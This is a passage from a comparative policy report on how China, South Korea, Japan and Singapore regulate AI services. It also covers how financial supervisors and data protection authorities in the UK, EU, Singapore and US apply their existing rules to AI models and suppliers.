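Under the 2023 measures, the CAC can still inspect a service after the provider has filed, and can make the provider explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. It can warn or publicly criticise a provider that breaks the rules, or set a deadline for corrections. If the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious, the CAC can suspend the service. Fines come from other statutes. The largest, under the personal information law, is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

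The penalties the CAC publicises are often much milder. In September 2026 it described a company in Jiangsu that ran two websites relaying users' questions to several large models without the required security assessment. The company got a warning and an order to correct the problem. A company in Sichuan had also skipped the assessment and had failed to label the text and images its program generated. Officials took the program offline, according to 新华网's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026).

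The CAC also runs campaigns. One that started in April 2026 targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, according to 经济日报's *清理违法违规信息600余万条 中央网信办出手整治AI应用乱象* (2026). In its first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, 崔 reports in *1.4万余款AI产品、2.6万余个账号被处置！网信办出手了* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by October. Some of the 14,000 may have been filed, but the public list still leaves out a large part of the market.

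The police also inspect AI services. Their cybersecurity bureau checked filed and registered services during 2026 and published its conclusions on 6 December. It warned companies that a filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety ("准入程序，不是安全证明", quoted in 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026)). Some firms had bought security equipment and never used it. App developers also can't rely on the underlying model's filing, because they are responsible for their own registration and assessment.

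### Content control and safety control

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. The national standard applies it to a chatbot that incites separatism and to one that leaks someone's medical records. The same filters and test questions often serve both safety and security. For example, a chatbot that helps a user plan a bombing fails the Chinese standard for producing illegal content, and would also fail a UK safety test.

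On one reading, the system is censorship with some consumer protection attached. The standard requires at least 200 blocked or monitored keywords for each risk to socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for the other risks. Refusal tests have to cover only those two groups. The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a model escaping its developer's control. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview could reach 90% if its answers avoided the listed risks. Findings from the police bureau, itself part of the Chinese state, support this reading. The bureau found that most operators were still concentrating on reducing the wrong content their models produced, and had little verifiable control over what happened to data and outputs.

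On the other reading, China has built the kind of pre-launch oversight that Western safety campaigners have asked for, but uses it mostly on speech. The ChinaTalk piece makes this comparison in its title, which refers to the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed. Officials already test models before public release and can keep a service off the market. CSET, an American research centre that translates Chinese documents, points out that other countries also recognise several of the risks listed in the standard, such as bias and leaks of personal information. The standard also requires companies to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document without legal force, covers weapons and loss of control.

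The first reading describes the published tests better. The second is correct that the CAC could add dangerous capabilities to its question banks without new legislation, but writing good tests for them would require specialists whom a content regulator may not have. The rules would still not cover models that are not available to the public.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit, is China's nearest equivalent to a national safety institute. It links existing research bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents Chinese work on AI safety abroad and gives foreign institutes and officials a contact for comparing, for example, methods for detecting deception. Its members test models, but the association can't demand access to a model or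 keep one off the market. It also plays no part in filing, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot goes to the CAC.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers both developers and the businesses that build services on their models. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the duties fall on three kinds of AI:

- generative AI, whose providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces
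- high-impact AI, used in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, whose providers must manage risks and keep a person in charge
- high-performance AI, meaning models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, whose developers must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act and can investigate a company and order it to correct or stop a violation. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), it can fine a company that disobeys such an order, refuses an inspection or fails to appoint a required representative in Korea. Missing labels can also lead to a fine. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,400, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*), while the EU's cap for a large model provider is at least €15 million.

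Companies are unlikely to be fined for now. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest. Shin & Kim note that it covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, though the US International Trade Administration says the ministry may still act in exceptional cases. During this period, the ministry is mainly giving advice, including through a help desk.

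Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) contrasts this "minimal enforcement" with the EU, where, it says, a tool needs extensive government evaluation before launch. That overstates the difference, since most providers of high-risk systems in the EU will assess their own systems. The two systems differ more in what happens to a company that gets its assessment wrong.

In July, during the grace period, the Korean business newspaper Edaily reported that industry was still worried about how to tell whether a system counts as high-impact. Members of parliament introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. The most far-reaching, from the opposition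 politician Kim Sung-won, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. ZDNet Korea reported that by September a government-backed study group was drafting its own amendments and looking at agents and AI in robots.

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute. The Act has since given it a legal basis, which Britain's AISI lacks. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes its role as overseeing assessments of safety and trust. The institute also develops test methods and works with foreign institutes, while the ministry issues orders. British MPs have proposed a similar split between testers and enforcers. Korea could offer them useful evidence once the ministry starts enforcing the Act and companies learn whether what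 they tell the institute is used in enforcement cases.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. Most of it aims to encourage research and wider use of AI. It requires businesses that use or supply AI to cooperate with government measures, but sets no penalty for those that don't.

The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister, with all cabinet ministers as members. Its main task is to draft a national AI plan, and the cabinet adopted the first one in December 2025. The headquarters coordinates ministries but doesn't license models or rule on complaints.

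When AI harms people's rights, the Act directs the government to analyse what happened and use the findings to give businesses guidance, advice or information. In October 2025, after users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made clips of well-known anime characters, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe Japanese copyright. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control a few days earlier, so it is hard to tell how much the request achieved.

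This approach is stronger than its formal powers suggest. Japanese ministries have a long tradition of "administrative guidance", informal requests that companies usually follow because they will need the same ministry's goodwill later. A foreign developer with no office in Japan has less reason to comply. Ministries can also use older laws, such as those on medical devices and personal data.

Japan's government set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, before the Act, within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. The institute writes guides for companies, including one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies can follow these guides without submitting a model to the institute. The institute also helps ministries use the same methods.

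### Singapore's voluntary tests

Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, introduced a set of tests called AI Verify in 2022. A foundation with members such as Google, Microsoft and IBM has helped develop it since 2023.

A company runs AI Verify on its own computers. The software tests, for example, whether a lending model makes more mistakes about women than about men, or whether small changes to the input disrupt its results. The company also answers questions about its procedures, such as who can overrule the system, and has to point to evidence. The software then produces a report that the company can show to customers or keep private. There is no overall pass mark, and a good report doesn't mean that the government considers the system safe.

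The original software suited models that classify or predict, and was of little use for chatbots. In 2024 the foundation released Project Moonshot, which tests language models with standard questions and helps testers attack them. In 2025 a pilot matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot addressed a weakness of AI Verify, which relies on companies to test their own systems, but only for organisations that volunteered.

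The government has continued to add guidance, publishing a framework for AI agents in January 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所, lists it as the first such framework from any government.

The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University has served as Singapore's AI Safety Institute since 2024. Its researchers study how to test models, build them more safely and trace AI-generated content. Like the Korean and Japanese institutes, it takes part in the international network's joint tests.

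Voluntary tests suit Singapore, a country of six million people that needs foreign AI companies more than they need it. A bank choosing between two suppliers might also insist on seeing a test report, which would give companies a commercial reason to run the tests. Companies that sell directly to the public face much less of this pressure, because few people ask for test results when choosing a chatbot.

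### A foreign chatbot opens in four countries

A Canadian company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans to offer a new general-purpose chatbot in all four countries, running it from servers in Canada.

| Country | What must happen before launch | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| China | The company tests it, officials test it, and it gets a filing number | The CAC can suspend it or have it blocked |
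| South Korea | The company prepares notices and labels and appoints a local representative | The science ministry can order a halt if the company breaks the Act |
| Japan | Nothing under the AI Promotion Act | Nobody under that Act |
| Singapore | Nothing, though the company can test it with Moonshot | No AI body, though the media regulator can have websites blocked over illegal content |

China would take the longest. Companies file through their local cyberspace office, so the Canadian company would presumably need a Chinese subsidiary or partner, and China's limits on foreign investment would apply too. Foreign brands can complete the process. A filing for Apple's AI features on tablets and laptops was completed in November 2026, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The Canadian company could instead put its brand on a Chinese model that already has a filing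 and register only the app, but it would then be launching a different chatbot. If it served Chinese users from Canada without filing or registering, the CAC could ask other agencies to block it.

In South Korea the company does not need approval for the chatbot, but it does need a representative because its revenue is above 1 trillion won (about $662 million). A smaller company would need one if it earned 10 billion won from AI services or had a million daily users in Korea.

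A month after launch, researchers find that the service will write working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The Chinese tests might well have missed this, since the standard doesn't list it as a risk, but the CAC could suspend the service within days.

The Korean ministry would first have to find a breach of the Act. If the chatbot's model was above the computing threshold, the ministry could argue that the company had failed to manage the model's risks. Below the threshold, a company that had labelled everything properly might not have broken the Act at all. If the company ignored an order to halt, the maximum fine would be about 0.001% of its revenue. Another regulator might have more success on different grounds. In February 2025, Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot.

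Japanese officials could ask the company to fix the flaw, and prosecutors could pursue anyone who used the ransomware. A Tokyo court convicted a man in 2024 of creating malware with the help of chatbots, but the companies behind the chatbots were not on trial.

Singapore's safety institute could reproduce the flaw and explain it to the company, as researchers anywhere could. Blocking the website would be a poor fit because the media regulator's powers are aimed at harmful published material, and the ransomware would appear only in private conversations. If the Canadian company refused to change the model, Singapore's most practical response would probably be to warn businesses and help them secure their computers.

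## Financial supervisors and AI

A company can launch a chatbot in Singapore without permission from an AI body, but a bank that offers the same chatbot to customers has to satisfy the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Financial supervisors, which regulate banks, insurers and investment firms, had rules that could apply to AI long before chatbots existed. Banks have relied on mathematical models for decades and have sometimes lost large sums when a model was wrong.

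In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades whose risk it measured with a new model. Part of the model ran on spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the trades look about half as volatile as they were. Supervisors call the danger of such errors model risk. Their rules require banks to keep a list of their models, rank them by importance, and have people who didn't build a model check it before and during use.

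Supervisors can also hold a named manager responsible for each part of a firm, require firms to treat customers fairly, and make firms control the outside companies they depend on.

### How British supervisors apply their rules

Three authorities share financial supervision in the UK. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Bank itself monitors risks to the whole financial system. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, none of them plans to write rules specific to AI.

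The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) issued principles on model risk for banks in 2023. The principles apply to any technology, but Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) explains in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the PRA deliberately included points relevant to AI. The principles work best for a model that the bank built itself, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default, because the bank's staff can examine the data and assumptions. Staff usually can't do this with a rented general-purpose model.

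The Senior Managers Regime makes a named person responsible for each important area of a firm. If something goes wrong there, that person must be able to show they took "reasonable steps" to prevent it. An FCA director told MPs that this puts individuals "on the hook" for harm AI causes consumers, according to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company had built, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA later used the regime to fine TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised that supplier. A manager who approves an AI agent because the developer says it is safe could face similar action.

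The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. An insurer would breach the duty if its chatbot dissuaded people from pursuing valid claims, even if no one there intended it.

Firms also remain responsible for work they outsource, so a bank can't excuse a failure by telling its supervisor that a supplier's model stopped working. Firms must identify the services whose failure would cause intolerable harm, decide how long each could be down, and test whether they could restore it within that time.

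### What the 2026 survey found

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA, best shows how much these rules now have to cover. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the firms that replied were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The supervisors warn against reading too much into the trend, because different firms replied each time.

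Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had introduced AI agents, mostly to help people make decisions. About two firms (2%) let agents start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments.

The findings on suppliers are more worrying. Outside companies provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. This is a rough measure of how much the sector depends on them, because it doesn't reflect how much money is involved or how important each relationship is. In the 2024 survey, the top three accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers and 44% of reported model providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*.

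凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside AI systems they use, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances about safety. Almost every firm had an AI policy, but only about half carried out continuous monitoring or periodic reviews. These figures are self-reported, so the true position is probably no better.

### The Treasury Committee and the replies

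In a report of 20 January 2026, nine months before the survey, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach to AI that left consumers and markets exposed. Its inquiry received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

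The committee asked the FCA and the Bank to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), it also asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. It asked the Treasury to use its power to bring the major AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision by the same date.

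Firms also complained to the committee, saying that unclear rules were discouraging them from adopting more advanced AI. Clearer guidance would address both complaints, since a manager who doesn't know what "reasonable steps" means may either avoid a useful system or approve a bad one.

Breeden rejected the phrase "wait and see" in her reply of 1 April. She cited the model risk principles, regular meetings with firms and joint work with AISI on what frontier AI agents could do to financial stability. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the financial system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

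She did not promise the dedicated stress test. The Bank is studying a range of economic scenarios and adding AI to its cyber exercises. It and foreign central banks are also simulating markets in which AI agents trade, to find out when the agents would all start to sell at once. This is a sensible place to start, because a conventional stress test measures whether banks would survive a specific shock, such as a fall in house prices, and nobody yet knows what the equivalent shock from AI would look like. But the Bank's simulations do not show whether an individual firm's own systems would cope, which was the committee's main concern.

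The FCA chose to publish examples of good and poor practice rather than write new rules. It released them in October in *AI in financial services* (2026), within the committee's deadline.

### Live testing and the Mills Review

Some of those examples came from AI Live Testing, in which the FCA works with firms as they try AI on real customers and markets. The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms and started the first in October 2025. The uses include handling complaints, supporting financial advice and helping people deal with debt, according to PwC's *Scaling customer-facing AI*.

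When firms test AI in front of their regulator, supervisors learn things they would not learn from paperwork, such as whether customers in debt understand what an AI assistant tells them. But the sample is small, and the firms that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest.

The FCA's board also asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to look further ahead. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, concludes that the existing rules are sound but will come under strain as people hand more decisions to AI. It describes five human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who only watches it act within agreed limits.

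The UK's financial rules become harder to apply at different stages as AI becomes more autonomous. The Senior Managers Regime works well until people only observe the AI, when a manager would struggle to prove that anyone had real control. The Consumer Duty becomes harder to apply at about the same stage, because an agent that makes thousands of small decisions can harm a customer before she notices. The resilience rules come under pressure much earlier, because firms can share a weak supplier even if they all use AI only to draft letters.

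Mills is also concerned about AI tools that don't come from financial firms. About 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while 9% use a traditional adviser. Someone who loses money by moving their pension on a general chatbot's advice may be unable to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about its developer, as they could about a regulated adviser.

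British financial regulation covers specified activities, including personal recommendations on investments. A developer can argue that it offers general information and isn't in the business of giving advice. That argument weakens as chatbots learn more about the user and tailor their answers. Mills recommends that the FCA review within three to six months how people use general chatbots for money matters and whether the regulatory boundary is still in the right place.

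He also suggests that the FCA ask the government for stronger powers, including the power to directly use the consumer law that the CMA now enforces. He suggests that it work more closely with other regulators too, through bodies such as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The FCA's board decides whether to act on any of his suggestions.

### Which suppliers Britain has designated

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created the power that the Treasury Committee wanted ministers to use. It lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then supervise the supplier together.

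The scheme began on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury designated no companies for 18 months. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover the relevant companies in the Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle groups, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The list contained cloud suppliers but no specialist AI developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The Treasury can add more companies at any time, and Breeden confirms that an AI supplier would qualify if its failure threatened financial stability.

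A designated company must run resilience tests, assess itself regularly and report major incidents, as Verdict explains. It must send incident reports to supervisors and affected firms, and supervisors can order a review by an outside expert, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Banks still have to manage their own suppliers.

The supervision covers only the "systemic" services that the company sells to the financial sector. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell access to AI models through their clouds, so supervisors may be able to oversee some models this way, depending on whether they treat model access as a systemic service or only the underlying servers.

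### The AI Act and DORA in the EU

Under Article 74(6) of the EU's AI Act, the national authority that supervises a financial firm is also the market surveillance authority for the high-risk AI systems that the firm sells or uses, but only where the system is directly connected with the financial service. In Germany, the financial supervisor therefore oversees a bank's credit-scoring tool, while the Bundesnetzagentur oversees the same bank's CV-screening tool.

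The Act lists two financial uses of AI as high-risk. One is assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list doesn't include AI systems that manage a bank's own investments, regardless of the potential losses.

A country can choose a different authority if it makes sure the bodies coordinate. The European Central Bank directly supervises the euro area's largest banks but doesn't become their market surveillance authority. National authorities must pass on to it any findings that could matter to its supervision.

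The Act also avoids some duplication by letting banks meet most of its quality management requirements through the internal governance rules they already follow, and keep AI records with their other regulatory records. The European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. But the Act adds a duty for private banks that use AI to score borrowers. They must first assess the effect on borrowers' fundamental rights, which private employers using AI hiring tools don't have to do for applicants.

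These duties start on 2 December 2027, so Article 74(6) gives supervisors little to enforce against credit scoring until then. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers whether any technology a financial firm uses stays secure and working. A two-day outage of a credit-scoring model is therefore a problem under DORA, while unfair scoring of single mothers is a problem under the AI Act.

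DORA makes firms keep a register of their technology suppliers. For important services, firms must have a plan for leaving the supplier and a contract that gives them and their supervisors the right to inspect it. The EU's three financial authorities use the registers to work out which suppliers the sector depends on most. In November 2025 they named 19 as critical, including the four cloud groups that Britain later designated. The list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

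One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each critical supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the authority can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company that turns over €10 billion a year could pay up to about €274,000 a day, or roughly €50 million over six months. The authority cannot impose this penalty for ignoring a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

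### Singapore and the United States

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to every financial institution and to all AI, including generative models and agents. A firm would list its AI systems and rate each one by the harm it could do, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Systems with higher ratings would need more testing, human oversight and monitoring. The authority planned to give firms 12 months to adapt after it finalised the guidelines.

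Breaking the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines is not an offence. But the authority considers how well a firm follows them when it judges how risky the firm is, so banks treat them as more than advice. Singapore is therefore much stricter about AI in banks than about AI elsewhere, where companies can choose whether to run the government's tests.

The guidance that American federal supervisors issued in 2011 defined model risk for banks around the world and influenced the British principles. In April 2026, however, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with guidance aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance covers conventional models, including many that use machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

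The guidance covers an American bank's model for predicting defaults, but may not cover a chatbot that helps its staff decide on the same loans. Other rules still require the bank to operate safely and manage its suppliers. But its risk managers have no agreed federal method for checking generative models, the kind they have least experience with. Singapore's broader approach is better on this point because a firm can at least start from a complete list of its AI. New York may eventually fill some of the gap by overseeing developers, since it has put its new AI office inside the state's financial regulator.

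### Eight banks and one model provider

Suppose eight British banks rent the same model from an American developer that the Treasury has not designated. The model reads messages from customers whose payments the banks have blocked as possible fraud, and decides which payments to release. On a Thursday evening the developer updates the model. The new version misinterprets a common way of describing a house purchase and leaves thousands of genuine payments blocked.

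Mills warns that a fault can look minor inside any one firm and serious only across the market. Each bank might see a small rise in complaints and not investigate until after the weekend. He wants the FCA to build AI tools that compare firms in near real time. Without them, supervisors would probably learn about the problem from a newspaper or from house buyers who couldn't collect their keys.

Once supervisors know about a problem, they can act quickly against the banks. They can demand records, order banks to put people back in charge of blocked payments, and make them compensate customers. Putting people back in charge requires enough trained staff, and a bank that cut its fraud team because the model performed so well may have no good way to comply.

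Supervisors have much less power over the developer. Under an older part of British financial law, the PRA can require a bank's supplier to provide information that bears on financial stability. The banks' contracts may also let supervisors inspect the service. Neither lets them order the developer to restore the old version. The banks could ask for this, and a joint request from eight large customers would be hard to ignore, but it would rest only on commercial pressure.

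The Treasury could designate the developer, but designation is useful only if it comes before a failure, and the Treasury must first gather evidence and consult. The first four designations took 18 months.

If the Treasury had already designated the developer, the developer would have to report a serious incident to the supervisors and the affected banks, and the supervisors could direct it to restore the old version. The developer might reply that the service never failed, since the model answered every message on time. Supervisors could respond that the scheme's rules also cover damage to the integrity of firms' data and systems, but the rules are much better suited to a power cut at a data centre than to a model that has become slightly worse.

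| Provider's position | What supervisors can demand of it | How they can enforce this |
|---|---|---|
| UK, not designated | Information relevant to financial stability, and whatever its contracts with banks allow | Mainly by restricting what the banks do |
| UK, designated | Information, tests, incident reports and specific changes | Public censure, or limits on serving British financial firms |
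| EU, critical under DORA | Information, inspections and an answer to recommendations | Daily penalties for refusing information or inspection; orders to banks to suspend the service |
| US, covered by the Bank Service Company Act | Examination, as if the bank did the work itself | Orders to the provider or the banks |

Under the British scheme, supervisors cannot fine designated suppliers. Their strongest sanction is to stop a supplier from serving financial firms, which would cut off all eight banks from a model they use every day. Supervisors would hesitate to do this for the same reason that Britain would hesitate to shut a leading developer out of its market.

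The American law is older and in some ways stronger. Since 1962 it has let bank supervisors examine outside companies that do certain work for banks. Congress wrote it with bookkeeping and cheque sorting in mind, and a developer could dispute that providing a general-purpose model counts as the kind of work it covers.

None of these financial laws was written to let officials examine a model's internals and find out why it fails. The EU's AI Office can demand the weights of a general-purpose model, but only if it suspects a breach of the AI Act or a systemic risk, and blocked house payments might be neither. British supervisors could ask AISI to investigate, but AISI would need the developer's cooperation.

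Buying the model through a designated cloud company would help only partly. Supervisors could make the cloud company keep the service running and report failures. The cloud company could perhaps keep the older version available, if its contract with the developer allowed this, but it couldn't repair a model that another company had trained.

In another version of the case, the model has no fault to repair. Suppose the eight banks use it to review loans to small builders, and after house prices fall it advises all of them to stop lending on the same day. The advice could be reasonable for each bank but disastrous for builders, who would have nowhere else to borrow. Each bank's model validators would find that the model had worked as intended, and the developer would have broken no rule. Supervisors would have to deal with the banks, for example by encouraging them to use different models or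 lowering the capital they must hold so that they can keep lending.

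## Data protection authorities and AI

Data protection law protects only living people. If the eight banks' model refuses a loan to a builder who trades under her own name, she can complain to a data protection authority because the model used information about her, but a building company with identical accounts can't.

Data protection law covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The EU's law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both put most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Both also apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or UK respectively, so an authority can act directly against an American developer.

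### How data protection law reaches AI

Developers train models on text they copy from the web, which includes people's names, opinions and illnesses. They need a legal basis for this, and because they can't ask millions of strangers for consent, they mostly rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, explains the test in a draft text, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The developer must have a legitimate interest and need the personal data to pursue it. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. A developer has a better case if it skips websites that clearly object to copying.

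Sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, is harder to justify. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, points out that none of the GDPR's exceptions for such data fits model training neatly. The EDPB's draft would tolerate accidental collection in some cases, on four conditions:

- the activity resembles that of a search engine
- the developer didn't mean to collect the data
- it was genuinely hard to know beforehand that the data would be there
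- the developer takes steps to stop the data from spreading

Developers may struggle to compare chatbots to search engines, because a chatbot may repeat what a page contained without naming the page, whereas a search engine sends the reader to it.

Data protection law also covers what a model produces. It requires personal data to be accurate, but chatbots sometimes invent facts about real people. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described him as the murderer of two of his sons. A developer can block answers about a person fairly easily, but it can't find and correct the false statement in the model's weights.

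People have rights when a computer makes an important decision about them without real human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In that case, the rules apply to the agency even if the bank makes the final decision to refuse credit.

None of this covers dangerous capabilities that involve no personal data. If a model can design a pathogen, a data protection authority may ask how the developer obtained the names and email addresses in its training data, but it has no power over that capability. The warfarin case also falls mostly outside data protection law. The company had to keep the man's message about his medication secure because it was personal data, but the bad advice was a mistake about ibuprofen rather than about him.

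### The UK's Information Commission

On 30 September 2026, the Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) as the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's powers all belonged to one person, the commissioner, whereas the new body's board members decide together, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement from DCMS, the culture department that sponsors the Commission. The Commission started with an interim chief executive and no permanent chair. On 26 November the government launched a review of its culture and governance, following an investigation into the former commissioner's conduct. DCMS expects the review's findings in early 2027, according to *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026).

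The UK's data protection regulator has kept its powers to demand information, inspect premises and order an organisation to stop using data. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer that turns over £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million. Since February 2026 it has also been able to make a company commission a report from an outside expert (Digital Policy Alert, *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner*). This could be especially useful for AI, because the regulator won't always have engineers who can examine a training process.

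The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can order organisations to stop processing personal data, and it has used this power against ordinary employers. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 staff to record their attendance. The ICO has mostly relied on persuasion with the large AI developers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes a supervision programme that began in 2025 with 11 companies. The regulator chose them for their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of riskier training data. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, have since made or promised changes, such as giving clearer information about how they use people's data. The regulator paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a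 formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

The regulator also concedes that current training practices still make it hard for developers to comply with British law, and it has raised the problem with ministers. Enforcement is awkward because developers train their models in much the same way, so if the regulator fined one, it would be hard not to fine the others. It may be waiting for Parliament to change the law or for developers to change their methods, and neither is likely to happen quickly.

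### Britain's new rules on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British rules on decisions made without a human. Under the old Article 22, which still applies in the EU, an organisation can't leave a decision with legal or similarly significant effects entirely to a computer unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it.

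Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Articles 22A to 22D replaced the UK's general ban on automating significant decisions on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a human to review it. The ICO described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

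Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent, or a contract or law that calls for the decision together with a substantial public interest. For example, an online lender can now let software refuse a loan on the basis of income and past debts, but will probably need the applicant's explicit consent if the software also considers payments to a cancer clinic.

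These rules apply only if no human is meaningfully involved, and human involvement is easy to fake. A recruiter who rejects 200 applications in ten minutes, always following the software's ranking, adds nothing to the decisions. The ICO published a report on automated recruitment alongside its draft guidance in March 2026 and took comments on the guidance until 29 May (ICO, 2026).

The new approach makes automation easier for businesses, and the right to human review is valuable to people who use it. But the approach moves the work of policing bad decisions from the organisation to the person affected. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people often don't know that AI is being used in ways that affect them. A job applicant who never reads the notice is unlikely to challenge a rejection. Under the old rule, the employer would have needed an exception before automating the decision.

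### The unfinished code on AI

Britain's regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The regulations requiring it came into force on 12 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026), which expected the code to be published before the end of the year. Courts must take such a code into account where relevant, so it carries more weight than ordinary guidance, though ignoring it isn't itself an offence.

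The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was still preparing its statutory AI code in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a study of online advertising, described the regulator's AI guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November. The ICO's call for evidence on AI agents, which will feed into the code, closed on 20 November. Its themes include agent security, record-keeping and the identity of the controller, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

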